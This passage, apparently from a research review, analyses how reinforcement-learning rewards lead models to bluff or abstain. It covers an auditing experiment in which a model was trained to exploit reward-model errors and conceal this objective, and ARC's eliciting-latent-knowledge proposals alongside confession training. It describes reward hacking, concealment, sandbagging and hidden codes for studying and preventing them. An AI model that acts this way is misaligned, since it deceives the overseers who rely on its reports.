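Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a reward of this kind. Suppose a model is given a Python function and answers "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can check by running the function. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because tests might miss a bug. The reward is *r* for a valid counterexample, zero for an invalid one, and *b* for answering "correct", whether or not the function is correct.

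On a buggy function, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt at a counterexample earns *r* only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability *p*, so it earns *pr* on average.

Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language in which a program can check both kinds of answer. In each problem, the model is given some facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. It answers "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A valid proof earns 1, a valid list earns *r*, and an invalid list earns nothing. "Derivable" without a valid proof earns *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately reward these unproved claims so that "derivable" can stand in for "correct". They measure honesty as the share of underivable problems that the model calls underivable.

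GRPO trains the policy on groups of sampled answers. When a group contains both bluffs and honest attempts, training favours the attempts if *pr* is greater than *b*. The main model, with 3 billion parameters, started with a *p* of 0.77 on problems with two-step proofs. If *r* is 1, an attempt there earns 0.77 on average, so training favours honesty when *b* is 0.6 but bluffing when *b* is 0.8.

### The pull of the other problems

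That comparison leaves out the derivable problems, where "derivable" is the right answer. Training on them also makes the model more likely to answer "derivable" on underivable problems. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition that includes this effect.

Let *h* be the probability that the model answers "underivable" to a given problem. On average, the problem's push on that answer is proportional to h(1 − h) times the difference in expected reward between the two answers. The factor h(1 − h) is largest at *h* = 0.5 and near zero when the model almost always gives the same answer, because a group of identical answers leaves GRPO nothing to compare. Adding up the pushes from all the problems, a training step raises honesty on underivable problems when

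W_t (p̃r − b) − s W_o c > 0

Dividing by W_t b gives the condition in the form that the paper uses:

p̃r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s W_o c / (W_t b)

- **p̃** is the success rate *p*, averaged with more weight on the underivable problems to which the model still gives both answers.
- **W_t** is the sum of h(1 − h) over the underivable problems, a measure of how many are still undecided. **W_o** is the same sum over the derivable ones.
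- **c** is how much more the right answer earns than the wrong one on a derivable problem, about 1 here.
- **s** is how far training on a derivable problem moves the answer to an underivable one, compared with training on another underivable problem.
- **κ** (kappa) is therefore the derivable problems' pull towards bluffing, relative to the effect of *b* on the underivable problems.

The researchers estimated *s* from the model's gradients as 1.03, so training on either kind of problem moved the answers to both kinds about equally. At the start, W_o was 1.57 times W_t. With *b* at 0.6, κ was about 2.7, and honesty would have risen from the first step only if p̃r/b had exceeded 3.7.

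None of the runs had a ratio that high, yet many ended honest because κ soon fell. As the model settled on "derivable" for nearly all derivable problems, W_o shrank, and in the tracked runs κ was close to zero after 13 to 18 steps. The outcome then depended on how *pr* compared with *b*. With *r* at 1, *b* had to be below about 0.77 for a run to end honest. If κ had stayed at 0.5, *b* would have had to be below about 0.51.

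Because κ falls, honesty should dip early in training. At pr/b ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99 per cent to between 84 and 94 per cent, then recovered to between 94 and 98 per cent. A developer who looked only at the first 20 steps would have concluded that these rewards taught the model to bluff.

The condition gives only the direction of a single small step, and it replaces interactions between individual problems with averages. Many implementations of GRPO also divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation, but the condition assumes a version that doesn't. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division would lower the threshold for their main model to about *r* = *b*, but they didn't train a model with it.

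### A checker compared with random pay

The success rate *p* also changes during training. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gives any "underivable" answer to an underivable problem a reward of *r* with probability equal to the starting model's *p*, whether or not the list is valid. Both give the same average reward at first, but only the checker's average rises as the lists improve.

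| Starting model and its pr/b | Final honesty with the checker | Final honesty with random pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step proofs, 0.80 | 0% in every run | 0% |
| Two-step proofs, 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| Two-step proofs, 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0–1% in four runs |
| Two-step proofs, 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| Three-step proofs, 0.92 | 20%, 47%, 36% | 0–0.2% in three runs |

Just below the threshold, bluffs replace honest attempts while the checker makes the remaining attempts more successful. When the effective ratio started at 0.95, the attempts improved in time. Their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 by step 160, which raised the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07. The researchers attribute about 11 points of a 12-point improvement in the training samples to better lists, rather than to the model attempting only easy problems. When the ratio started at 0.80, honest attempts disappeared before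 they had improved enough.

Above the threshold, the model stayed honest even with random rewards, but its lists didn't improve. A policy can therefore learn to give the right verdict from a reward that doesn't depend on the evidence, as long as that verdict earns a higher reward on average.

The race also suggests starting with a generous reward and reducing it later. For the three-step problems, the researchers first trained the model with rewards only for valid proofs and lists, which raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77 and the model's ratio from 0.92 to 1.07. They then switched to the rewards that had left the original model 20 to 47 per cent honest, and the model with the extra training ended up 78 to 82 per cent honest.

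### Code, abstention and paying too much

The code experiments used two small models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coder and Phi-3.5-mini. Half of the 674 test programs had a bug. The table shows the models' verdicts before training and at the end of each run.

| pr/b | Qwen: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
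|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

The runs at a ratio of 1.25 were still recovering from the dip when they ended. At 3.00, the models found more bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. The two kinds of problem influence each other, so a large enough reward for finding bugs pushes the model towards answering "buggy" everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov had estimated a ceiling of about 2.2 from the gradients.

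Training at a ratio of 2.00 raised overall accuracy, the average of the two columns for each model, from 73 to 76.5 per cent for Qwen and from 69.5 to 72 per cent for Phi. At a ratio of 3.00, it was 69 per cent for Qwen and 69.5 per cent for Phi. The best reward produced only a small gain, and increasing the reward for the honest verdict further removed it. Each cell comes from a single run, so small differences between cells mean little.

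In another run, the researchers trained the Qwen coder only on buggy programs, which makes κ zero. The early dip disappeared, as predicted, but after 30 steps the model labeled every program buggy.

Saying "I don't know" can also be a bluff if it earns reward more reliably than trying to answer. In the abstention experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on grade-school mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three leaves the comparison within a group unchanged, so *b* is λ and *r* is 1 + λ. The starting model was right 70.1 per cent of the time when it answered, which puts the threshold at a λ of 2.34. With a penalty four times that large, the model learned to say "I don't know" to at least 99 per cent of the test problems, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before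 training.

In all seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. That is encouraging for a rule with no fitted constants, but most of the measured limits are based on one or two runs, and the largest model has 3.8 billion parameters.

### The truth remains readable after the collapse

A policy that always answers "derivable" might no longer represent which goals are derivable. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the starting model's activations at the end of the question. The probe distinguished derivable from underivable problems with 99 per cent accuracy. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to ten models that had collapsed on the two-step problems.

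The AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, although the models now called at most about 1 per cent of the underivable problems underivable. Length didn't indicate whether a problem was derivable, because each underivable problem was a copy of a derivable one with one condition in one rule changed.

However, training had shifted the probe's scores for underivable problems towards "derivable", so with the original cutoff it misclassified 55 to 98 per cent of them. A developer who relied on that cutoff would have missed most of the bluffs. Correct labels for some new problems would fix this, and probes retrained with such labels were about 98 per cent accurate.

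Part of the reward may have helped preserve this knowledge. A valid proof earned 1 while an unproved claim earned only 0.6, so the model still benefited from working out what followed from the facts. In the code task, "correct" earns the same for every program, and once a model always gives that answer, nothing encourages it to keep track of bugs. The study reports no probe results for code, so it is uncertain whether a model would retain its knowledge of bugs.

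### A policy that learned about the reward model's errors

A policy may also have information about the reward itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described an experiment at Anthropic that gave Claude 3.5 Haiku such information. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Haiku on synthetic documents that described these errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, using example answers and a simulated reward model that had those errors.

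The remaining five errors did not affect the reward during this training, but the model's average rate of exploiting them also rose substantially. The model also began to exploit new errors described in a news article in the prompt, and did so more often than when a similar article described the biases of other evaluators, such as mathematicians. Versions not trained on the synthetic documents did this much less. The model had evidently learned a general tendency to do what reward models supposedly like, and this tendency drew on what it had learned from the documents.

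The simulated reward model contained nothing about the five held-out errors, so no one could have predicted the policy's behaviour by inspecting it. The policy's information about these errors was also false, because no reward model in the experiment had them. A policy can act on a belief about its reward that the rewards it received never confirmed.

The researchers also trained the model not to reveal any of this, then had four teams look for its hidden objective.

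| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | No discovery | More than 70 |

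A sparse autoencoder decomposes a model's activations into many features, and researchers interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Team 1 found a feature that was active on the synthetic documents, which made up 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data the teams received. Another technique, prefilling, means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. One opening, about what the model "should remember not to mention", led it to mention reward models or RLHF in 11 per cent of samples.

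Marks and colleagues later found that a small, separate embedding model could locate the same documents as Team 1 from the same query, without access to the audited model. Team 1's feature may therefore have simply detected text about the behaviour of AI systems, rather than the model's hidden knowledge. Better evidence of hidden knowledge comes from cases where the embedding search failed, such as recipes to which the model had added chocolate. Features related to reward-model errors were active there too, although the text didn't mention reward models.

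The information wasn't entirely latent either, because the model could list all 52 errors when asked about the fictional Oxford study that supposedly discovered them. Team 4 could have asked the same question but never learned about the study.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using preference pairs instead of reinforcement learning. This model also exploited the held-out errors. Having the original model write the user's side of a conversation had revealed information in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it continue a text about the assistant had done so in 11.4 per cent. After the replication was trained in concealment, both techniques revealed information in almost none of its samples.

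The replication found a feature that was active when the model exploited several errors and when it read the synthetic documents. The sparse autoencoder had been trained on the ordinary Llama model, so an auditor might not need to train a new one. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran no audit, so they couldn't say whether someone unaware of the objective would have recognised what the feature meant.

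### The dispute over misleading by ordinary RLHF

In these experiments the researchers created the gap deliberately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues claimed that a standard training procedure could produce a similar gap unintentionally. They trained policies to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The policies became better at convincing human evaluators that their work was correct, but no better at the tasks.

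Other researchers later examined the code and disputed that the procedure was standard. In the story task, the policy received only the beginning of each story, which for almost nine questions in ten wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check it.

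The critics reran one version of the story experiment. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked the policy to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70 per cent during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly as the reward increased.

The correction reversed the result in that experiment, but the missing text doesn't explain all of the difference. When the critics shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts must account for the rest of the difference. The critics repeated neither the tests with human evaluators nor the programming experiment, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

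Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to represent raters who have no time to read a long text. They also said that popular training software often truncates inputs, and that they had neither prompted the policy to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for deception. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but granted that people could differ on what counts as unintended.

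The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since raters often see only part of the evidence, as in the formal models discussed earlier. It is less convincing about the policy, because a policy without access to the relevant part of the story has to guess, and a confident wrong argument from it doesn't indicate that it knew the right answer. On most of the story questions, neither the policy nor the reward model had the information, so the 2024 result is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to hide what they know.

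### Finding out where the knowledge is

The dispute is a reason to check each network's inputs before probing the network. A developer can ask a careful reader whether the text each network receives is enough to determine the answer. If it isn't, and the network couldn't have learned the fact in pretraining, no probe will recover it.

The next step is to train one correctness probe on the reward model's activations and another on the policy's, using the same labelled answers. Both networks should read exactly the same text, because a policy that has just reasoned about a problem can draw on its written reasoning, and a reward model that sees only the final answer might do equally well if given that reasoning. Repeating the test with each network's normal input would then show how much the reasoning contributes. The earlier control, a probe on an unrelated model, applies here too.

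| Probe on the reward model | Probe on the policy | Where the knowledge probably is | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Both | A better reward head or better labels |
| Accurate | Near chance | The reward model | A better reward head or better labels |
| Near chance | Accurate | The policy | Checkable evidence from the policy, or a probe on the policy |
| Near chance | Near chance | Neither, as far as these probes can tell | More evidence or a more capable model |

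A probe result near chance is weaker evidence than an accurate one, so the developer should also look at the policy's behaviour. The Datalog model wrote valid lists in 77 per cent of its attempts before training, which shows without a probe that it could often work out the truth. Sampling many answers, or briefly training a copy of the policy that is rewarded only for valid evidence, might reveal the same ability after a collapse.

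A policy can share knowledge that only it has. A counterexample gives a scoring program the relevant fact in a form it can check, and a policy could give evidence to a reward model in the same way. For claims that can't be supported with checkable evidence, the developer would have to read the policy's activations. It would be better to use those readings to choose which answers careful raters check than to use them as a reward.

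These probes would not have detected the tendency that Marks and colleagues trained into their model, because that tendency concerned what reward models supposedly like, not whether an answer was correct. The news-article test suits that case better. A developer can prompt the policy with an article describing an invented reward-model error and measure how often the policy exploits it. The developer can then compare that rate with how often the policy follows the same preference when the article attributes it to someone else.

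## Proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, applied to a reward model

A developer who finds that a reward model's score leaves out information in the model's activations still needs a way to train a better reporter. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of proposals and described a counterexample to each. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked the public for more proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win, a proposal had to handle every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals.

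A counterexample rules out a worst-case guarantee by showing that a method can fail, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail on an actual reward model. Some proposals that fail ARC's test look useful for reward models, while others depend on features of the SmartVault that reward models don't share.

### Better-informed raters

In one proposal, a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who checks three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated this observer would contradict the operator's label. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred. This reporter fits every label but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands.

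For a reward model, the equivalent is to plant errors. A writer takes a correct answer, makes a copy with a mistake that raters would probably miss, and labels the original as better. In the worked example, the correct answer won only 44 per cent of comparisons. If planted pairs made up 11 per cent of the data, the correct answer would win about half, provided the reward head couldn't distinguish planted errors from natural ones. If it could, it would score the planted pairs correctly and still score the wrong answer higher elsewhere. The proposal works well for reward models, but only for the kinds of mistake that writers can invent.

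ARC's next proposal gives people AI assistants that do research and explain the results. Developers might train these assistants through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume that such methods work as intended, but their counterexample is that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that produces explanations. For instance, a network that predicts how a protein folds may need much less computation than one that can explain why it folds that way.

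With a reward model, assistance raises the checking rate and requires no change to the head. In the worked example, a small rise in that rate near the break-even point made a large difference to the policy. Assistants that explain only some errors could therefore still be worth having, although they offer no protection on questions they can't explain.

Several contestants proposed extrapolating from a series of better and better evaluators. A developer could have raters judge the same pairs after a minute, ten minutes and an hour, record the time allowed for each choice, and train a reward model to predict how the preference changes with time. If the checking rate rose from 10 to 30 to 50 per cent, the correct answer's lead over the wrong one would go from −0.94 to −0.24 to +0.41. Pairs with a trend like this would be good candidates for a full check. But errors that nobody finds within an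 hour produce no trend. The Alignment Research Center also warns that a model trained on such data may behave badly when asked about an evaluator far better than any in the data.

### Critiques before the score

A reward model can supply some of this assistance itself by writing a critique before it scores an answer. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a design in which a model writes a critique and a scoring head then reads the prompt, the answer and the critique. Generative reward models have no scoring head. Like a prompted judge, they compare two answers in writing and end with a verdict, but developers train them on preference data.

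A model can name an error when it writes a critique, which it can't do with a single number. Writing the critique also gives it a chance to work out something it hadn't yet computed. However, the model can be rewarded for the right verdict even if its critique is wrong, and when it chooses between two answers, it will often be right by luck.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reward models' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which raters explain their preferences. The rate was typically 20 to 30 per cent, but reached 44 per cent for one 7-billion-parameter model. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

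The measured rate depends heavily on the standard. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that study found a rate of 26.1 per cent, while *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 12.4 per cent on the same dataset. *R-Align* used Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference explanations and to compare critiques with them, so Gemini 3 Pro's own rate of 5.6 per cent, the lowest *R-Align* reported on HelpSteer3, may be too low.

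Unsound critiques from a reward model may be a sign that training a policy against it will go badly. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two generative reward models whose verdicts were about equally accurate (74.7 and 74.1 per cent). The first gave unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts and the second for 40 per cent. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance collapsed with the first model and kept improving with the second. The reward models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't prove that the critiques caused the different results.

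Training on verdicts alone can make critiques worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split raters' explanations into separate reasons and measured what share of them a model's critique recovered. The share fell from 25.1 to 21.1 per cent after training on verdicts alone, but rose to 37.2 per cent when the reward also depended on the reasons. After verdict-only training, 62 per cent of the model's stated reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other, up from 18 per cent.

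If these models had knowledge that their verdicts left out, we would expect the opposite mismatch, in which the critique identifies an error but the verdict doesn't reflect it. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that this rarely happens, since wrong verdicts almost always came with wrong critiques. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for its reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. So a critique can contain information that the verdict leaves out, but these results don't suggest that this is common after ordinary training.

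It is harder to say whether critiques catch errors that a scalar score misses. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, Wang, Liu and colleagues list scores of 60.6 per cent for a scalar model and 90.3 per cent for a generative one, both with 8 billion parameters. On JudgeBench, another test, the two models score 62.5 and 62.6 per cent overall. The models have different backbones and training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the critique. Testing this properly would mean training both kinds of model on the same backbone and labels, then counting the errors that only one of them catches.

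Models may also write critiques that are too lenient. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticise its own mathematics as it worked. After training on examples alone, the model's critiques correctly judged 98.8 per cent of its correct answers but only 11.4 per cent of its wrong ones. A reward for the critiques raised the share of wrong steps it identified from 31.6 to 57.3 per cent.

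That kind of reward requires someone to know which critiques are right. When developers use human critiques as the standard, the ELK problem returns in the critique itself. One test in *EnGRICH* (2026) compares the claims in a critique with a checklist made from human feedback:

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

Here M is the number of matches, *a* the number of claims in the critique and *h* the number of items on the checklist. If the checklist has four items and the critique makes three claims that all match, F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. If the critique also points out a real error that the raters missed, F1 falls to 6/8, or 0.75. The training reward of Wang, Liu and colleagues depends on the order of the reasons. Listing the missed error last would leave the reward at 0.75, but listing it first would cut the reward to 0.48. Both measures favour a human simulator over a direct translator.

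### Penalties on the reporter

ARC also considered training penalties that might favour the direct translator. ARC assumes that the labels contain no errors, so both reporters fit them equally well and even a small penalty on one is enough to make training favour the other. When raters' mistakes follow a pattern, the two reporters don't fit the preference data equally well. In the worked example, scoring the correct answer higher raised the loss, and a penalty large enough to outweigh that would probably distort much else that the head learns. The penalties are therefore more promising for a head trained only on comparisons that raters could check.

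The simplest penalty is on complexity. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to find where the predictor stores each fact. ARC's counterexample is a very large predictor that represents the vault atom by atom. The rules for translating atoms into "diamond" could then be longer than a description of human reasoning.

A penalty on computation time is also meant to favor the direct translator, which can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to work through a person's inferences for each question. Christiano and colleagues find this idea more promising, but simulating a person's inferences could still be faster than translating if the inferences people make about the training examples are easy.

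Neither penalty separates the direct translator from the human simulator well in a reward model. A linear head has one weight per activation and performs the same multiplication whichever reporter it implements. The backbone has also learned from human writing, so it has probably already computed what people would believe, and a human simulator can read that from the activations as easily as a direct translator can read the truth.

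Weight decay, one of ARC's examples of a complexity penalty, would instead favour whichever feature is more prominent in the activations. Suppose correctness shifts the activations by one unit in some direction, and appeal to raters shifts them by four units in another. To create a score difference of 2, the head needs a weight of 2 if it uses correctness but only 0.5 if it uses appeal. A penalty on squared weights would then be 16 times as large for the direct translator. The penalty would help if correctness were the more prominent feature, but a developer would have to measure which feature is more prominent.

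Another penalty discourages the reporter from using the predicted video. The predictor computes the video last, so a human simulator cannot answer until then, while a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. In the counterexample, the robber first rigs the camera and only later decides whether to steal. The viewer's belief is therefore determined before the diamond's fate, and the fastest reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

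This penalty could do harm in a reward model, because the evidence the rater sees is the network's input, not its final output. Early layers can detect length and formatting, while correctness probably takes more layers to compute. A head that had to rely on early layers might therefore depend more on these surface features. Middle layers sometimes work better than the last one, but that doesn't support a general penalty on later layers.

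Some contestants proposed that the reporter's answers should change only gradually as the world does. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster in each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives similar answers throughout, but the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC objects that the predictor's activations may not change gradually with the world. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would be a small change with a large effect on the meaning. A linear reward head already meets the requirement, since a small change in the activations can change its score only slightly. But a linear head that predicts approval meets it too, so the requirement gives no reason to expect an honest head.

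### Consistency between related answers

A human simulator may report tampering in one situation and fail to report the same tampering in another where people can't see it. ARC therefore considered penalising reporters for inconsistent answers across many inputs. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which checks people can apply and gives answers that pass them all. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample inconclusive, because passing enough checks might take more computation than answering honestly.

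A developer could write two versions of the same record, one with an error message at the top of the log and one with it buried in the middle. The agent's work is equally good in both, so training can penalise any difference between their scores. Suppose raters notice the error in 90 per cent of comparisons when it is at the top and 10 per cent when it is buried, like the two topics in the worked example. Without the penalty, the head would score the wrong answer higher whenever the error was buried. If the penalty makes the score gap between the correct and wrong answers the same in both versions, the correct answer scores higher in both, as long as the error is at the top in more than about 34 per cent of comparisons.

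This is one of the more promising proposals for reward modelling, because it applies what raters learn from a clear presentation to an unclear one. The labels still matter, since a head that scored both versions too highly would be consistent. The developer also needs a way to make errors more visible. Reordering or shortening a log may do this even when nobody knows where the error is, but some errors will stay hidden in every version. Scores for those could be consistent but wrong, for the same reason that contrast-consistent search can't exclude a human simulator.

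### Scores that vary with the model's state

When two vaults produce identical video but the diamond is safe in only one, a human simulator can't give different answers. Contestants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed to pick a possible world that fits the video, then describes that world. Its answers vary a lot but contain no information about the diamond.

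The proposal requires a reward model that receives more information than the raters, such as an agent's commands as well as its log. Suppose raters prefer a silent log to some alternative half the time, and half of the silent logs come from runs in which something failed. A head that always scores the two equally has an average loss of 0.693. An honest head that scores the silent log one point above the alternative when nothing failed, and one point below when something did, has a loss of 0.813. A head that instead scores it one point above or below depending on whether the commands contain an even number of characters has the same loss, if even and odd counts are equally common.

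The labels therefore penalize honest and random variation equally, and a bonus for variation would reward both equally. A few correct labels would distinguish them, but the distinction would then come from the labels rather than the proposal. The proposal doesn't transfer to reward models by itself, even as a method that works on average.

### Other contest entries

The most common way to improve on a bonus for variation was to require that the reporter's answers help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check. A single score leaves much less room for such a code than a written critique does, especially if the developer rounds the score.

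A critique's usefulness to another model can be a misleading measure of its quality even when it contains no coded message. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics whose comments help another model revise its answers. It notes that an irrelevant critique can earn a high reward if the revision improves for other reasons. Its judge therefore checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. This closes one loophole, but it still depends on a judge that can recognise a real weakness.

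Another group of entries would compress the predictor's state to remove whatever lets the reporter predict people's beliefs. ARC replies that the most efficient compression might use a human simulator, keeping only what a person would conclude. Fein and colleagues tried a related method, removing bias directions from reward models, which helped with length bias but not with sycophancy. The approach may help on average against biases that a developer can name.

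Entries that penalise the reporter for resembling a model of human behaviour conflict more directly with reward modelling, because the labels a reward model is trained on are human behaviour. ARC's objection to these entries is that a human simulator could be obfuscated so that nobody could detect the resemblance.

Some contestants proposed training several reporters and keeping those that agree. ARC answers that human simulators can agree too. In the worked example, if a developer trained 100 reward heads on 300 comparisons each, about 98 would prefer the wrong answer. Disagreement between heads can reveal that there is too little data, but agreement is not evidence that the raters were right.

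Some proposals would update an honest reporter in small steps as the predictor grows. This would fail if a larger predictor began to represent the world in a new way. With a reward model, a developer could try this by adapting an existing reward head to each new backbone. Other proposals would use the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor and then check whether the reporter's answers to other questions remained plausible. That test has no direct equivalent for a reward head, which answers only one question.

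### Confessions

In a more recent proposal, the policy reports on its own answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this method, developed at OpenAI. After the policy answers, it writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did so, and any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

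Proponents of confession training argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession judge's reward, though they don't claim that the judge is impossible to fool. Suppose a genuine solution to a programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50 per cent chance. Hacking then earns more reward on the task. But even if a false denial fools the confession judge half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That seems likely, because the model can show how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

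To test this, the researchers used the same weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers. The accuracy of the confessions still rose to nearly 100 per cent.

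In tests on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, training generally made models more likely to admit that the behaviour had violated a requirement. Results on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, appeared to get worse. In most of those cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Failures to confess were also more common when models were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally, and a confession can only reveal what the policy knows.

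In a forum discussion of the post, critics argued that the method still faces the ELK problem. If an answer contains a fault that no judge would notice, the confession "this is fine" is as hard to check as the answer itself. One critic imagined a case where the judge has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing tampering, but an honest explanation has a 5 per cent chance of confusing the judge and losing the reward, so concealment yields a higher expected reward. Another called the method mostly a rediscovery of the starting point of ARC's contest.

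A denial here is like an unproved "correct" in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, because it is rewarded when nobody can refute it. In the critic's example, a denial succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and an honest confession 95 per cent, so the reward for confessing to serious tampering would have to be about 5 per cent larger than the reward for denying it to make confession the better choice. If the judge understood only one such confession in five, the reward would have to be about five times as large. Rewarding confessions too much could lead to false ones, like the false bug reports in those experiments.

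One of the researchers replied that confessing may be the safer strategy for a model that can't perfectly predict what the judge will miss. They are also exploring giving the judge more computation than the policy, and heavily penalising confessions that omit tampering. Another participant suggested planting opportunities to cheat that developers know about in advance, which resembles ARC's idea of taking labels from the operator. A critic answered that honesty in planted cases might not carry over to real ones, especially if the model could tell them apart.

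The participants also disagreed about whether imperfect rewards matter much. One argued that language models learn well from poor human ratings, and that training might strengthen an existing tendency to report honestly even if some rewards were wrong. Another replied that models can tolerate noise in the ratings but not bias. The two topics in the worked example illustrate bias, because the raters' errors were concentrated where the reward model could recognise them. ELK also concerns biased labels, because a human simulator earns the reward whenever an honest reporter does, and also when the judge is mistaken.

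As critics point out, confessions provide no worst-case guarantee. They have an advantage when a fault is hard to find but easy to verify once someone points it out, and many current reward hacks are probably like that. Barak and colleagues also note that the confessing model has access to the activations behind its original answer, which an outside monitor lacks, but they haven't yet tested how much this improves confessions.

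A standard reward model can't produce a confession, because it outputs only a number. A generative one could write a second output about the weaknesses of its verdict, but these experiments trained the model that performs the task, not a reward model. If the reward model read the policy's confession while scoring the same answer, the admission would lower the original reward and give the policy an incentive to hide problems. It would be safer to collect confessions as reports of flaws in the reward model and use them to correct the labels for later training.

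### How the proposals transfer

None of these proposals has a worst-case guarantee. The better candidates for good average performance are those that change the labels or the evidence. "Unknown" in the table means that published trials may exist.

| Proposal | What it needs | Tried on a reward model? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Writers who can invent realistic mistakes | Unknown | Misses mistakes that no writer can think of |
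| AI assistance or debate | Assistants that explain errors honestly | In a limited form, with lie detectors and simulated raters | Some knowledge may be too costly to explain |
| Extrapolation to better raters | The same pairs judged with different amounts of time | Unknown | No trend for errors that nobody finds |
| Critique before the score | Correct critiques to learn from | Yes | Right verdicts for wrong reasons, and critiques that copy human oversights |
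| Penalties on complexity or computation time | Labels without systematic errors | Unknown | The backbone probably already represents what people believe |
| Penalty on using what people observe | Facts that the network computes before the rater's evidence | Unknown | The rater's evidence is the network's input |
| Consistency between related answers | Versions that make the same error more or less visible | Unknown | Scores can be consistent and wrong |
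| Bonus for varied scores | A model that reads more than the raters | Unknown | Random variation earns the same bonus |
| Usefulness to another AI | A second model and a task for it | On critics that guide revisions | Hidden codes, or improvement for unrelated reasons |
| Removing information about people's beliefs | A way to identify that information | In part, by removing bias directions | Can remove useful information or leave the bias in place |
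| Agreement between reporters | Several separately trained heads | Unknown | All of them learn the same raters' mistakes |
| Confessions | A judge that can verify an admission | Unknown; OpenAI trained policies | No incentive to admit faults that the judge can't detect or understand |
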